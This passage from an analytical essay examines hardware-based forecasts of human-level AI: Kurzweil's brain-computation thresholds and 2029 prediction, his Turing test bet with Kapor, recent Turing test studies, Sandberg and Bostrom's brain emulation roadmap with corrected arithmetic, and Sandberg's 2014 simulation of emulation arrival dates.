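| 2008 article | 2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2020 | 2029 |
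| 2024 book | 10¹⁴, according to a reviewer | – | 2029 |

Kurzweil based his original estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ on a count of the brain's connections. In 2005 he instead used 10¹⁶, as the computing power needed to simulate what every brain region does. Halving the threshold moves the date given by his formula by less than a year, so he could keep 2023 as the predicted date.

By the formula, $1,000 would not buy the 10¹⁹ cps that the same book gives for a detailed simulation until about 2031. A human-level AI running on a $1,000 computer in 2029 therefore depends on the coarser simulation being good enough. AI Impacts also cites a passage from the book's main text in which $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, whereas the formula in the appendix gives 2026.

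The figure of 10¹⁴ for the 2024 book comes from *Will our children become cyborgs?*, which adds that Kurzweil expects enough computing power to arrive "soon" afterwards if 10¹⁴ proves too low. His threshold has fallen by a factor of 200 since 2001. On his formula, that moves the hardware date about seven years earlier, to 2016 or 2017. With a doubling time of sixteen months, the date would move about ten years earlier.

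If a 200-fold change in the threshold leaves the date for human-level AI where it was, the date cannot depend closely on the threshold and is instead a judgement about software. The hardware calculation only supports the claim that computers will be ready in time, and any sufficiently low threshold would do that. This position is coherent, but the formula does not favour 2029 over 2025 or 2040, even though its constants are given to two decimal places.

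A more sympathetic explanation is that two errors cancelled out. Computing became cheaper more slowly than Kurzweil expected, but matching the brain may also take less computing than he thought. At the 2025 price of an H100, the newer threshold of 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second cost $1,300 in chips, so by that measure $1,000 worth of chips almost matched a brain. The older threshold of 10¹⁶ cost $130,000, which is 130 times the $1,000 that Kurzweil forecast for 2023.

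A more realistic firing rate also brings his 1999 calculation down to 10¹⁴, which is a good independent reason for the lower figure. But the threshold was revised after most of the price changes had happened, so the revision does not make the original hardware forecast a success.

Kurzweil's fixed date makes his prediction easier to score than Moravec's forecasts, which slipped by 46 years over about two decades. The prediction was also bold. Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts collectively expected human-level AI around 2060. The consensus on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was between the 2040s and 2050s when he began drafting his 2024 book, and by May 2022 it had reached 2029. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, he will deserve credit for the date, but that would not show that estimating the brain's calculations was a good way to predict it.

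### Objections to the curves and to copying the brain

*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* objects that Kurzweil picks the examples that suit him. The 2005 book has many graphs of exponential growth in memory, clock speeds, internet hosts and other technologies, but does not discuss the many technologies that failed to follow the pattern.

Kurzweil's general answer is that individual technologies do level off, but the law describes the larger process in which new ones replace them. This makes the law hard to refute, since anyone can say that a technology that stopped improving just hasn't been replaced yet. However, the 2029 forecast could be right even if the law isn't universal, as long as computing has become cheap enough by then and some method of producing the software has worked.

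In his 2005 book, Kurzweil answered the objection that the brain is too complicated to copy. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reproduces the list that includes it. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known version of this objection in 2011. They argued that exponential improvement in scientists' instruments does not by itself make scientific understanding grow exponentially. They described a "complexity brake" that slows researchers as they study a natural system more closely, because they need more specialised knowledge and have to account for more special cases.

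Kurzweil replied that the brain's basic design cannot be that complicated, because it has to fit in the genome. Human DNA contains about 3 billion letters, or roughly 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and he estimated that compression would leave about 50 million bytes, half of them for the brain. A design of 25 million bytes cannot specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must build large areas from repeated patterns and fill in the rest by learning.

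The biologist PZ Myers had attacked this argument in 2010, after Kurzweil used it in a talk. Myers objected that the genome mainly determines which proteins cells can make and is not a plan of the brain. He argued that a brain develops through countless interactions among those proteins, the cells and their surroundings, so nobody could work out the result from the DNA sequence alone. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to do so. He expected brain scans to reveal the design, and used the genome only to estimate how much information the design contained.

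That answers the charge that Kurzweil wanted to work out the brain's design from the genome, but it does not answer Allen's objection. A system with a short description can still be very hard to understand. The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording failed to understand with the methods of neuroscience has a design far smaller than 25 million bytes, and the roundworm's nervous system is also small but hard to understand.

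Allen and Greaves have so far been closer to right than Kurzweil about copying the brain. This matters less to the 2029 forecast than either side expected, because companies built language models without first needing neuroscientists to explain how the brain works.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil's predictions are often hard to score because of how he words and interprets them, a problem John Rennie examined in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Kurzweil had counted 108 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book and rated 89 "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct". One of the 108 was that people would commonly use translation software to talk by phone with speakers of other languages. He defended it by pointing to phone apps released at the end of 2009, and conceded only that one could quibble about the word "common".

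Kurzweil has a written bet on his 2029 prediction. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) is a $20,000 bet on whether a computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, says that none will, and Kurzweil says that one will. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

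Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, based his case on embodied experience. A judge may ask about anything in human life, and a computer has no body, senses or feelings to draw on. Kapor argued that most of what people know about physical and emotional experience is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down, so a machine that learned by reading books would miss it and a clever judge could expose the gap. He also doubted that information processing fully describes the mind, since hormones regulate emotion and emotion shapes thought.

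In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) argued that machines will also have bodies, real or virtual, and can learn from direct contact with people and from watching human interaction over the web. He considered the hormone system far simpler and slower than the network of neurons. He agreed that emotion is central and called responding to it the most complex thing people do, but saw no reason engineers could not come to understand it. He also noted that a computer would have to invent a human life story and defend it under questioning. Because this is harder than telling the truth, he expected a machine to need more than human intelligence to pass the Turing test.

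The rules in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, are demanding. In each trial, three judges interview one computer and three people, whom the judges must not know. Each judge spends two hours with each of the four, for a total of 24 hours of interviews by text. The computer must then pass two tests:

1. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
2. Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

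A committee of three settles the details. Kurzweil and Kapor each choose one member, and those two choose the third.

The rules do not say how many of a session's three or more trials the computer has to pass. If the judges could not tell the computer from the people, their rankings would be random, and it would on average pass the ranking test in at least half of the trials, but not in all of them. Passing one trial in three would therefore be fairly easy for such a computer, while passing all three could be hard.

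### Published Turing tests

Several language models have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted with a person and a computer at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. With the same instructions, they picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which is close to chance. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the study appeared in the journal PNAS in May 2026 and that GPT-5 also passed.

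The researchers included two weaker systems for comparison. Participants chose GPT-4o without the persona as the human 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, so a five-minute test is evidently a poor measure of intelligence when a system doesn't try to sound like a person.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested whether a model could also pass the Turing test in Finnish, a less widely spoken language with a smaller culture. The researchers expected the Finnish setting to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were correct in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. This met the preregistered criterion for a pass, but 36 games are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for the judges.

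Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's original instructions as closely as they could and got the opposite result. Only one participant mistook the language model for a person, and the researchers concluded that claims of a pass were premature. They tested GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the different result could come from the model, its instructions or the longer and stricter procedure.

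None of these experiments would settle the bet. A committee chooses its judges, who have two hours with each candidate, compared with five minutes for the whole conversation in Jones and Bergen's test. In two hours, a judge can return to earlier answers, look for contradictions in an invented life story and set problems that take time to work through. The short tests do count against Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge, since systems that learned mostly from text could discuss everyday life convincingly for five minutes. But his argument was about a skilled judge determined to expose the machine, and the longer interviews would test the machine against such a judge.

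Kurzweil acknowledges in his 2024 book that the test is also a flawed measure of human-level AI. Judges would recognize a computer that instantly solved any mathematical problem as a machine, so a highly capable system can pass only by hiding much of what it can do. A company could therefore build an AI that matched people at most intellectual work but failed the test because nobody had trained it to act like an ordinary person.

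Kurzweil has been strict about early claims that a machine has passed the Turing test. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed one in 2014, he posted a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot and found it lacking as a conversational partner. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a genuine pass, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In the 2024 book he wrote that the rules of the bet make the test much harder than other interpretations do, and he still treated a pass as a future event.

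The bet is still open in late 2026. In September, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported that Kurzweil is standing by his 2029 prediction. The rules let him call for an early session if he provides or raises the money, but the foundation does not have to run more than two before the final one in 2029.

Forecasters think Kurzweil is more likely than not to win his bet. On Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Metaculus users gave an 85% chance in October 2025 that an AI would pass under the bet's terms. Their median date for an AI first passing a long test with informed, adversarial judges was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. Traders in the prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him only a 60% chance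 in July 2025, but that market resolves to yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won.

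## Sandberg and Bostrom's thresholds for emulating a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's dates depend on the threshold, whereas Kurzweil kept his date even though he changed his threshold several times. Their 2008 report, which people in the field call the roadmap after its subtitle, lists eleven levels of detail at which software might copy a human brain and estimates the computing power needed for eight of them. For each of the eight, it gives two dates when sufficient hardware would be available, one based on the price trend of ordinary computers and one on that of supercomputers.

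### What the roadmap set out to date

The dates are for emulating a human brain, which is a narrower goal than human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation was easier to plan for because in AI, they wrote, nobody had "any clear metric of how far we are from success". Emulation requires scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model and running the model, and researchers can measure progress on each step. The roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom called it a first draft.

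Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes, at some chosen level of description. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

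An emulation can also succeed to different degrees. In the roadmap's terms, a functional emulation produces basic brain-like activity, such as a sleeping or waking state. A species generic emulation behaves and learns as humans in general do. An individual emulation also keeps most of one particular person's memories and skills.

A species generic emulation would count as human-level AI, since a machine can do a person's work without having any particular person's memories. Some of the roadmap's reasons for requiring more detail apply only to copying an individual. John Fiala, whose list of levels the roadmap adapts, thought that a model needed at least individual spiking neurons to capture what is specific to one brain. The roadmap's thresholds may therefore be too high for human-level AI, even if emulation is how it is achieved.

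### Why scale separation decides the level

Some systems have scale separation, meaning that a model can leave out detail below some scale. For example, engineers can predict how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep affecting large ones, so no prediction works without modeling the small eddies too.

If the brain has such a cut-off, its position determines the threshold. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for signals and connection strengths could replace the chemistry. It might also lie lower, between single molecules and their average concentrations. They thought it less likely that a model could treat whole columns of cortical neurons as its smallest units.

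Researchers have changed animals' decisions about what they sensed by stimulating single neurons. Small disturbances can therefore grow into differences in behaviour, which counts against emulating a brain with a model that averages over groups of neurons. The finding does not show that anything smaller than a neuron matters in the same way.

The way to find the cut-off is to emulate small nervous systems at several levels of detail and see which details make a difference. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed building one model at the highest possible resolution as a standard and then simplifying it until its behaviour changed. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed which biological details are necessary as a central unresolved question, and called it strictly empirical.

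Computing power can partly substitute for knowledge. Physicists understand how molecules move, so a molecular model of the brain needs little neuroscience but an enormous computer. A model built from whole brain regions would run on a modest computer, but its builders would have to know what each region computes. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no computing figures for their two coarsest levels, one of which is essentially classic AI. They expected that early emulations might need more detail than later ones, because nobody would yet know what could safely be left out. That would raise the threshold for the first emulation, whose arrival they wanted to predict.

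### The workshop poll

In an informal poll, the consensus among the workshop's participants was that emulation would require levels 4 to 6, which range from networks of spiking neurons to models that track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two people were more optimistic about coarser models. Another two suggested that the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, which follow protein complexes, although mature emulations could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala, who set level 4 as the minimum for an individual brain, thought at least level 6 was probably necessary to capture everything that neurons compute.

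The roadmap names thirteen participants, among them the economist Robin Hanson, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and the philosopher Toby Ord. Polling such a small and mixed group is a sensible way to decide which levels to study, but it provides little evidence about brains. Even the consensus spans seven orders of magnitude in computing power.

The roadmap also reviews biological evidence on the choice. Some of it favours level 4, because simple models of a neuron can do much of what detailed ones do. Izhikevich found that his simplified model could reproduce 21 features of real neurons, compared with 19 for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which takes about ninety times as much computation. But he was scoring his own model, and he compared only models of the cell body, without dendrites or synapses.

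The main reason to go to level 5 is that dendrites may compute. The case for level 6 is that hormones and other slow-acting chemicals can change how a whole network behaves, and that about 200 kinds of molecule take part in strengthening and weakening synapses. Much of that complexity may be backup machinery for a few basic functions, in which case a short rule could replace it. But an emulation needs some rule for changing synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that without one it would be like a severely confused person who cannot form new memories.

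They also rated a dozen other complications by how likely an emulation was to need them. They thought it would very likely need neurotransmitters and ion channels that biologists had not yet discovered, but expected these to be easy to add to a model. They rated glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, as a possible requirement. Modelling glia as finely as neurons would take at least ten times as much memory, but much less extra computation, because glial signals last for seconds. They rated the complications that could invalidate the forecast, such as quantum computation in the brain, as very unlikely.

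### From biological parts to FLOP/s

Each threshold is the product of three numbers:

**FLOP/s = number of parts × operations per part in each time step × time steps per second**

The time step depends on the fastest process in the model. Level 3 uses average activity, so 100 steps per second are enough. At level 4 the exact timing of spikes may matter, and Sandberg and Bostrom cautiously assumed that an emulation must resolve differences of about a millisecond, which requires 1,000 steps per second. Ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so level 5 requires 10,000 steps per second. Level 10 simulates single molecules and requires a million billion steps per second.

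| Level | What the model tracks | Parts × operations × steps | FLOP/s in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron groups | average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ × 1 × 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neural network | spikes and changing synapses | 10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²² |
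| 6. Metabolome | concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10¹⁸ × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | concentrations of proteins and activity of genes | 10¹⁹ × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | states of groups of joined proteins | 10²⁰ × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | where in the cell the complexes are | 10²¹ × 10³ × 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | position and motion of every molecule | 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

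Sandberg and Bostrom gave no figure for level 11, a quantum model of the brain. They said all these counts were order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". For level 6, for example, they divided the brain into 10¹⁶ compartments and assumed 100 relevant chemicals in each.

The arithmetic for two of the levels is wrong. The factors for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the figure in the roadmap. For level 5, the roadmap gives 10³ operations per compartment per millisecond but multiplies this by 10⁴ steps per second. A second has only 10³ milliseconds, so the total should be 10²¹, a tenth of the published figure.

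Each mistake moves a date by only one decade, but together they distort the comparison between the two levels. In the table, electrophysiology requires 10,000 times as much computing power as a spiking network, but correcting both mistakes reduces that factor to 100. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, also gives a factor of roughly 100 for replacing simple neurons with models that have many compartments.

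The memo estimates that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips and could run at up to five times normal speed. At the chip's peak 8-bit rate, an emulation running at normal speed would need 4 × 10¹⁸ to 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, close to the corrected figure for level 4.

The thresholds leave out the simulated body and environment that an emulated brain would need. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a complete body would take around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a convincing environment for all the senses several times that. Both are negligible compared with the thresholds for level 4 and above.

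### The dates for ordinary computers

To get from thresholds to dates, Sandberg and Bostrom used this formula for ordinary computers, where t is the year:

**millions of FLOP/s per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 × (t − 2007)/5.6)**

The 5.6 is the number of years they measured for MIPS per dollar to grow tenfold. The factor of 0.88 lengthens this to 6.36 years, because floating-point speed had grown a little more slowly than MIPS. By this formula, $1 million bought 2.33 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 2007. Level 4 needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is 5.63 orders of magnitude more. At 6.36 years per order of magnitude, $1 million would buy enough computing power 35.8 years later, in late 2042.

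The same steps reproduce every date in the roadmap's column for ordinary computers if the decimals are dropped. In the table below, the recalculated column applies the roadmap's supercomputer formula to a budget of $1 million, and the last column shows when $1 million would buy enough memory to hold the model.

| Level | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers, as published | Supercomputers, recalculated | Memory |
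|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron groups | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 | by 2008 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 | 2019 |
| 6. Metabolome | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 | 2029 |
| 7. Proteome | 2093 | 2048 | 2056 | 2034 |
| 8. Protein complexes | 2100 | 2052 | 2059 | 2038 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 2119 | 2063 | 2070 | 2043 |
| 10. Single molecules | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 | 2069 |

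The single years are less certain than they look, because the roadmap's range for the decade time runs from 3.5 to 8.7 years. Across that range, the formula gives 2029 to 2062 for level 4 and 2128 to 2309 for level 10.

The 6.4-year figure is also open to question. Sandberg and Bostrom got 7.7 years when they measured floating-point performance per dollar directly, which would move level 4 from 2042 to 2050 and level 10 from 2201 to 2242. They had less data for the direct measurement, which may be why they preferred to convert the MIPS trend.

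### The budget behind the supercomputer dates

The second formula starts from the speed of the supercomputer Roadrunner, 1.026 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and its price of about $100 million:

**millions of FLOP/s per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7)**

The roadmap gives $1 million as the budget for this column too, but its dates do not fit that budget. By the formula, $1 million bought 1.026 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2008, which is 4.99 orders of magnitude short of level 4. At 3.7 years per order of magnitude, $1 million would reach level 4 in 2026, but the roadmap gives 2019.

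A budget of $100 million shortens the gap to 2.99 orders of magnitude, which gives 2019, and also reproduces the other dates in the column. Sandberg and Bostrom probably started from the speed of the whole Roadrunner supercomputer and forgot that it cost a hundred times their stated budget of $1 million. With $1 million, every date would be 7.4 years later.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* repeats the mistake, giving the table's dates for levels 4 to 6 from both columns, still with a budget of $1 million. For a long time there were also few alternatives to the table. The organisers of Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), who included Sandberg, knew of no comprehensive evaluation of the field since the roadmap.

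A budget of $100 million is plausible for the first emulation of a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expected such a project to have access to one of the world's top 500 supercomputers and to share its cost with other users. But the column with the earlier dates assumes both faster growth and a hundred times as much money, so the two columns are not forecasts for the same purchase. At level 4, the larger budget accounts for 7 of the 24 years between them, and most of the rest comes from the faster growth rate.

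The roadmap gives a third formula but does not use it in the table. This formula assumes that the speed of the 500th-fastest supercomputer, a machine costing about $10 million, grows tenfold every 3.92 years. As published, it puts that speed at 9 million FLOP/s in 2008, which must be a mistake for 9 million million. With that correction, the machine reaches level 4 in 2027 and level 5 in 2043, close to the recalculated dates for $1 million.

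It is unclear whether a forecaster should prefer the trend for ordinary computers or the one for supercomputers. Sandberg and Bostrom treated ordinary computers as a lower bound on performance, since their makers were not all aiming for speed and had hardly begun to use many processors in parallel. Supercomputers gained speed by adding processors, but Sandberg and Bostrom warned that power and cooling might soon limit this. Supercomputer prices were also hard to establish. Roadrunner cost about $97 per billion FLOP/s, while a small home-built cluster of the time cost $48 and a Sun mainframe more than $496.

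### A billion-dollar project, a mouse and the middle of the century

Sandberg and Bostrom raised the budget to $1 billion for what they called a "Manhattan project". This thousandfold increase corresponds to three decade times, so the dates move 19.1 years earlier for ordinary computers and 11.1 years earlier for supercomputers.

The first adjustment is right and brings level 4 forward from 2042 to 2023. The second makes the earlier mistake worse. Subtracting 11.1 years from 2019 gives 2008, which would mean that $1 billion could buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the year the roadmap came out. At Roadrunner's price, $1 billion bought about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Because the published dates already assume $100 million, a budget of $1 billion is only ten times larger and brings the date for level 4 forward by 3.7 years, to 2015.

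The same arithmetic gives dates for animals. If the computing power needed is proportional to the number of synapses, a mouse brain needs a thousandth as much as a human one, so the hardware for it arrives 19 years earlier if computing improves at the slower rate, or 11 at the faster. The hardware for a cat brain, with 3% of the synapses, arrives about 10 or 6 years earlier, and for a macaque brain, with 14%, about 5 or 3. If hardware is the bottleneck, faster progress in computing leaves less time between the first emulated mouse and the first emulated human.

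Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrophysiology is detailed enough, emulating a human brain should be possible before the middle of the century. The corrected supercomputer dates still support this conclusion, because the date for level 5 moves only from 2033 to 2041. The conclusion is much less secure on the trend for ordinary computers, where $1 million would not buy enough computing power until 2068, and $1 billion would not until 2049. If the brain requires level 6, only the published supercomputer date and the date for a billion-dollar project on the supercomputer trend fall before mid-century.

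### Memory comes earlier

The roadmap has a separate table for the memory needed to hold the model. At level 4, each of 10¹⁵ connections takes 8 bytes, for a total of 8,000 terabytes. Level 5 takes 10,000 terabytes and level 6 takes a million. Memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years. At that rate, $1 million would buy enough for level 4 or 5 by 2019 and for level 6 by 2029.

The storage dates are mostly earlier than the processing dates because extra detail increases the computation more than the memory. Level 5 needs hardly more memory than level 4, but each part takes a hundred times as many operations and the program updates it ten times as often. At level 10, storing every molecule in a brain becomes affordable in 2069, more than 130 years before an ordinary computer could simulate the molecules' motion in real time.

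An emulation needs both enough memory and enough processing power, so it has to wait for the later of the two dates. One later summary of the roadmap overlooked this and reported that computers would be able to emulate a brain at the level of metabolites and neurotransmitters by 2029, which is the date for memory. The date for processing is 2044 on the published supercomputer trend and 2087 for ordinary computers. The mistake is easy to miss because the summary also gave 2019 for a spiking neural network, and that year appears in both tables.

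### Sandberg's 2014 simulation

The roadmap leaves its readers to choose a level, a budget and a trend for themselves. In 2014, Sandberg replaced those choices with random draws. His program generated 100,000 possible futures, each with its own assumptions, and recorded when the first human emulation arrived in each. It works in five steps:

1. It draws the necessary level of detail from a bell curve centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level, and looks up the computing power in the roadmap.
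2. It draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. It draws a random sample from historical data on computing prices and fits an S-curve. It then reads off the hardware date where the curve, multiplied by the budget, meets the threshold, a method that Toby Ord had suggested.
4. It picks a year within the next 30 for serious work on scanning to begin, and adds a random delay that averages about ten years.
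5. It adds a more variable delay for neuroscience, counted from the same starting year.

The emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. The median arrival date across the scenarios is 2064, with half of the dates between 2053 and 2080 and only 2.4% before 2040. Hardware is the last to be ready in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

The median includes only scenarios in which emulation arrives. In 20% of scenarios, computing levels off before it becomes cheap enough for emulation. If those scenarios count as failures, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is about 40% instead of 50%. Sandberg warned against taking the 20% as a serious estimate, since it follows from guesses about the brain and current trends in computing. He also assumed that emulation is possible in principle.

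Sandberg repeated the exercise with Nordhaus's price data, and then with plain exponential growth in place of the S-curve:

| Computing trend | Median | Middle half of dates | Scenarios that never reach the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main data set | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus's data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | none |

With Nordhaus's data, more than half of the scenarios fail, and the chance of an emulation by 2059 across all scenarios is only about 25%. The median among the successful scenarios is five years earlier because most of those that would have succeeded late now fail, so the earlier date doesn't make the forecast more optimistic. For a similar reason, hardware is the last requirement to arrive in only 32% of cases, while the share for neuroscience rises to 51%.

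Exponential growth gives by far the latest dates, even though it never stops and so eventually reaches any threshold. According to Sandberg, this is because an exponential fitted to the whole record follows the slow long-term average, while the S-curves pick up an acceleration after 2000 and project it forward. The S-curves also vary widely. In the main version, their 90% range for 2100 runs from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS per dollar, a span of 37 orders of magnitude.

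A possible unit error makes the hardware dates harder to trust. Sandberg wrote that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it takes more than 10²⁷ MIPS, which he described as roughly the proteome level. But 10²⁷ MIPS is 10³³ instructions per second, ten million times the roadmap's proteome threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP/s. The error doesn't affect the results if he only wrote the wrong unit, but if the program compared thresholds in FLOP/s directly with computing power in MIPS, it set the hardware requirements about a million times too high, and its hardware dates are probably two or three decades too late.

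The neuroscience dates depend on judgement alone. Sandberg considered the neuroscience the hardest part to estimate, because it would have to be compared with similar projects, and nobody can tell which projects are similar until the work is well advanced. He described the whole model as little more than a combination of his own guesses. Unlike a table of single dates, though, the model lets anyone who disagrees with a guess change it and see how the forecast changes.

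Sandberg thinks the order in which the requirements for emulation are met matters as much as the date. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and people will have years of warning. If neuroscience comes last, the field may appear to have stalled until a sudden breakthrough, when computers will already be far more powerful than an emulation needs.

To measure this surplus, Sandberg counted how many emulations $1 million would run when the first one worked. If hardware is the last requirement to arrive, the number is at most one. If scanning or neuroscience is last, the number is most often below a thousand, but in a quarter of the cases it reaches several billion. The largest surpluses occur when the brain is unexpectedly simple to emulate and the breakthrough comes late. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them.

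## How the choice of threshold moves the date

Sandberg's 2014 model draws its threshold at random because nobody knows which level of detail a brain emulation needs. Earlier forecasters had argued that this uncertainty has little effect on the date. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that an error of orders of magnitude in estimating the brain's capacity would shift his dates by only "a relatively small number of years". Sandberg and Bostrom thought they didn't need exact numbers because a tenfold increase in complexity adds only about five years.

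Both claims are calculated from an assumed growth rate. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of five years for each order of magnitude is the midpoint of the times their table assumes for a tenfold increase in computing power, 3.7 years for supercomputers and 6.4 for ordinary computers. Their workshop's consensus covered levels 4 to 6, whose thresholds are seven orders of magnitude apart. At five years per order, choosing level 6 instead of level 4 moves the date back 35 years. In their table, the difference is 25 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 on the trend for ordinary computers.

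Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that changing the threshold by a factor of 100 would move the date by about six years. At the rate Epoch AI has measured for AI chips since 2023, the same change would move it by nearly twelve years.

### Dates for five thresholds

The table below gives the year in which $1,000 buys enough computing power to reach each of five thresholds. The three columns that assume a fixed time per tenfold improvement start from the average AI chip sold in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on these chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. That is equivalent to 1.75 × 10¹¹ 8-bit operations per second, so $1,000 bought 1.75 × 10¹⁴. A threshold of 10¹⁹ is 4.76 orders of magnitude higher, and at 5.8 years per order of magnitude, reaching it takes 27.6 years, which gives 2053. The table treats 8-bit operations per second, FLOP/s and Kurzweil's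 calculations per second as the same unit.

| Threshold | Example of its use | Decade time 3.7 years | Decade time 5.8 years (current rate) | Decade time 6.4 years | Kurzweil's formula (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec's estimate from the retina | 2025 | 2024 | 2024 | 2017 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil's estimate for imitating each brain region | 2032 | 2036 | 2037 | 2023 |
| 10¹⁹ | Kurzweil's estimate for a detailed simulation | 2043 | 2053 | 2056 | 2031 |
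| 10²² | Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 | 2054 | 2070 | 2075 | 2039 |
| 10²⁵ | Sandberg and Bostrom's level 6 | 2065 | 2088 | 2094 | 2046 |
| Years from lowest to highest | | 41 | 64 | 70 | 30 |

At the current rate of growth, the date when $1,000 buys enough computing power ranges from two years ago to 2088, depending on the threshold. The growth rate also matters, but mainly for high thresholds. Changing the decade time from 3.7 to 6.4 years moves the date for a threshold of 10¹⁶ by five years and the date for 10²⁵ by 29 years.

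Other choices in the calculation move all the dates in a column together, so they don't change the 64 years between the top row and the bottom one. Starting from Google's TPU v6e, which Epoch AI rates at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, makes every date at the current rate about two years earlier. A larger budget also makes every date earlier. A simulation that needs 64-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones arrives at least five years later.

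### Accelerating, steady and slowing growth

Kurzweil's column has the smallest spread because his formula makes growth accelerate. Solving it for the year in which $1,000 buys a threshold C gives:

**date = 1900 + 188 × log₁₀((log₁₀ C + 11) / 6)**

The date here depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the threshold, so it changes even more slowly than it would with steady growth, where it depends on the logarithm alone. Raising the threshold tenfold delays the date by about 3.3 years at 10¹⁴ and only 2.3 years at 10²⁵.

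Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computation around 2023, and one cent to buy the same amount around 2037. He expected the computing power of the whole human race, which he put at ten billion brains, to cost $1,000 around 2049 and one cent around 2059. Each milestone after the first requires computing to become another 100,000 times cheaper, which moves the date back by 14, 12 and then 10 years.

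Kurzweil's claim about small shifts is therefore true of his formula, but only because the formula assumes an acceleration that did not occur. The formula also implies, implausibly, that by about 2080, $1,000 would buy the 10⁴³ operations per second needed to run Sandberg and Bostrom's model of single molecules. If each operation erased one bit, that computer would give off at least 3 × 10²² watts of heat, more than 100,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Reversible logic, which does not erase information, could in principle avoid this. Without it, Kurzweil's curve reaches one of the limits of matter and energy this century, though he wrote that computing would not approach them in that time.

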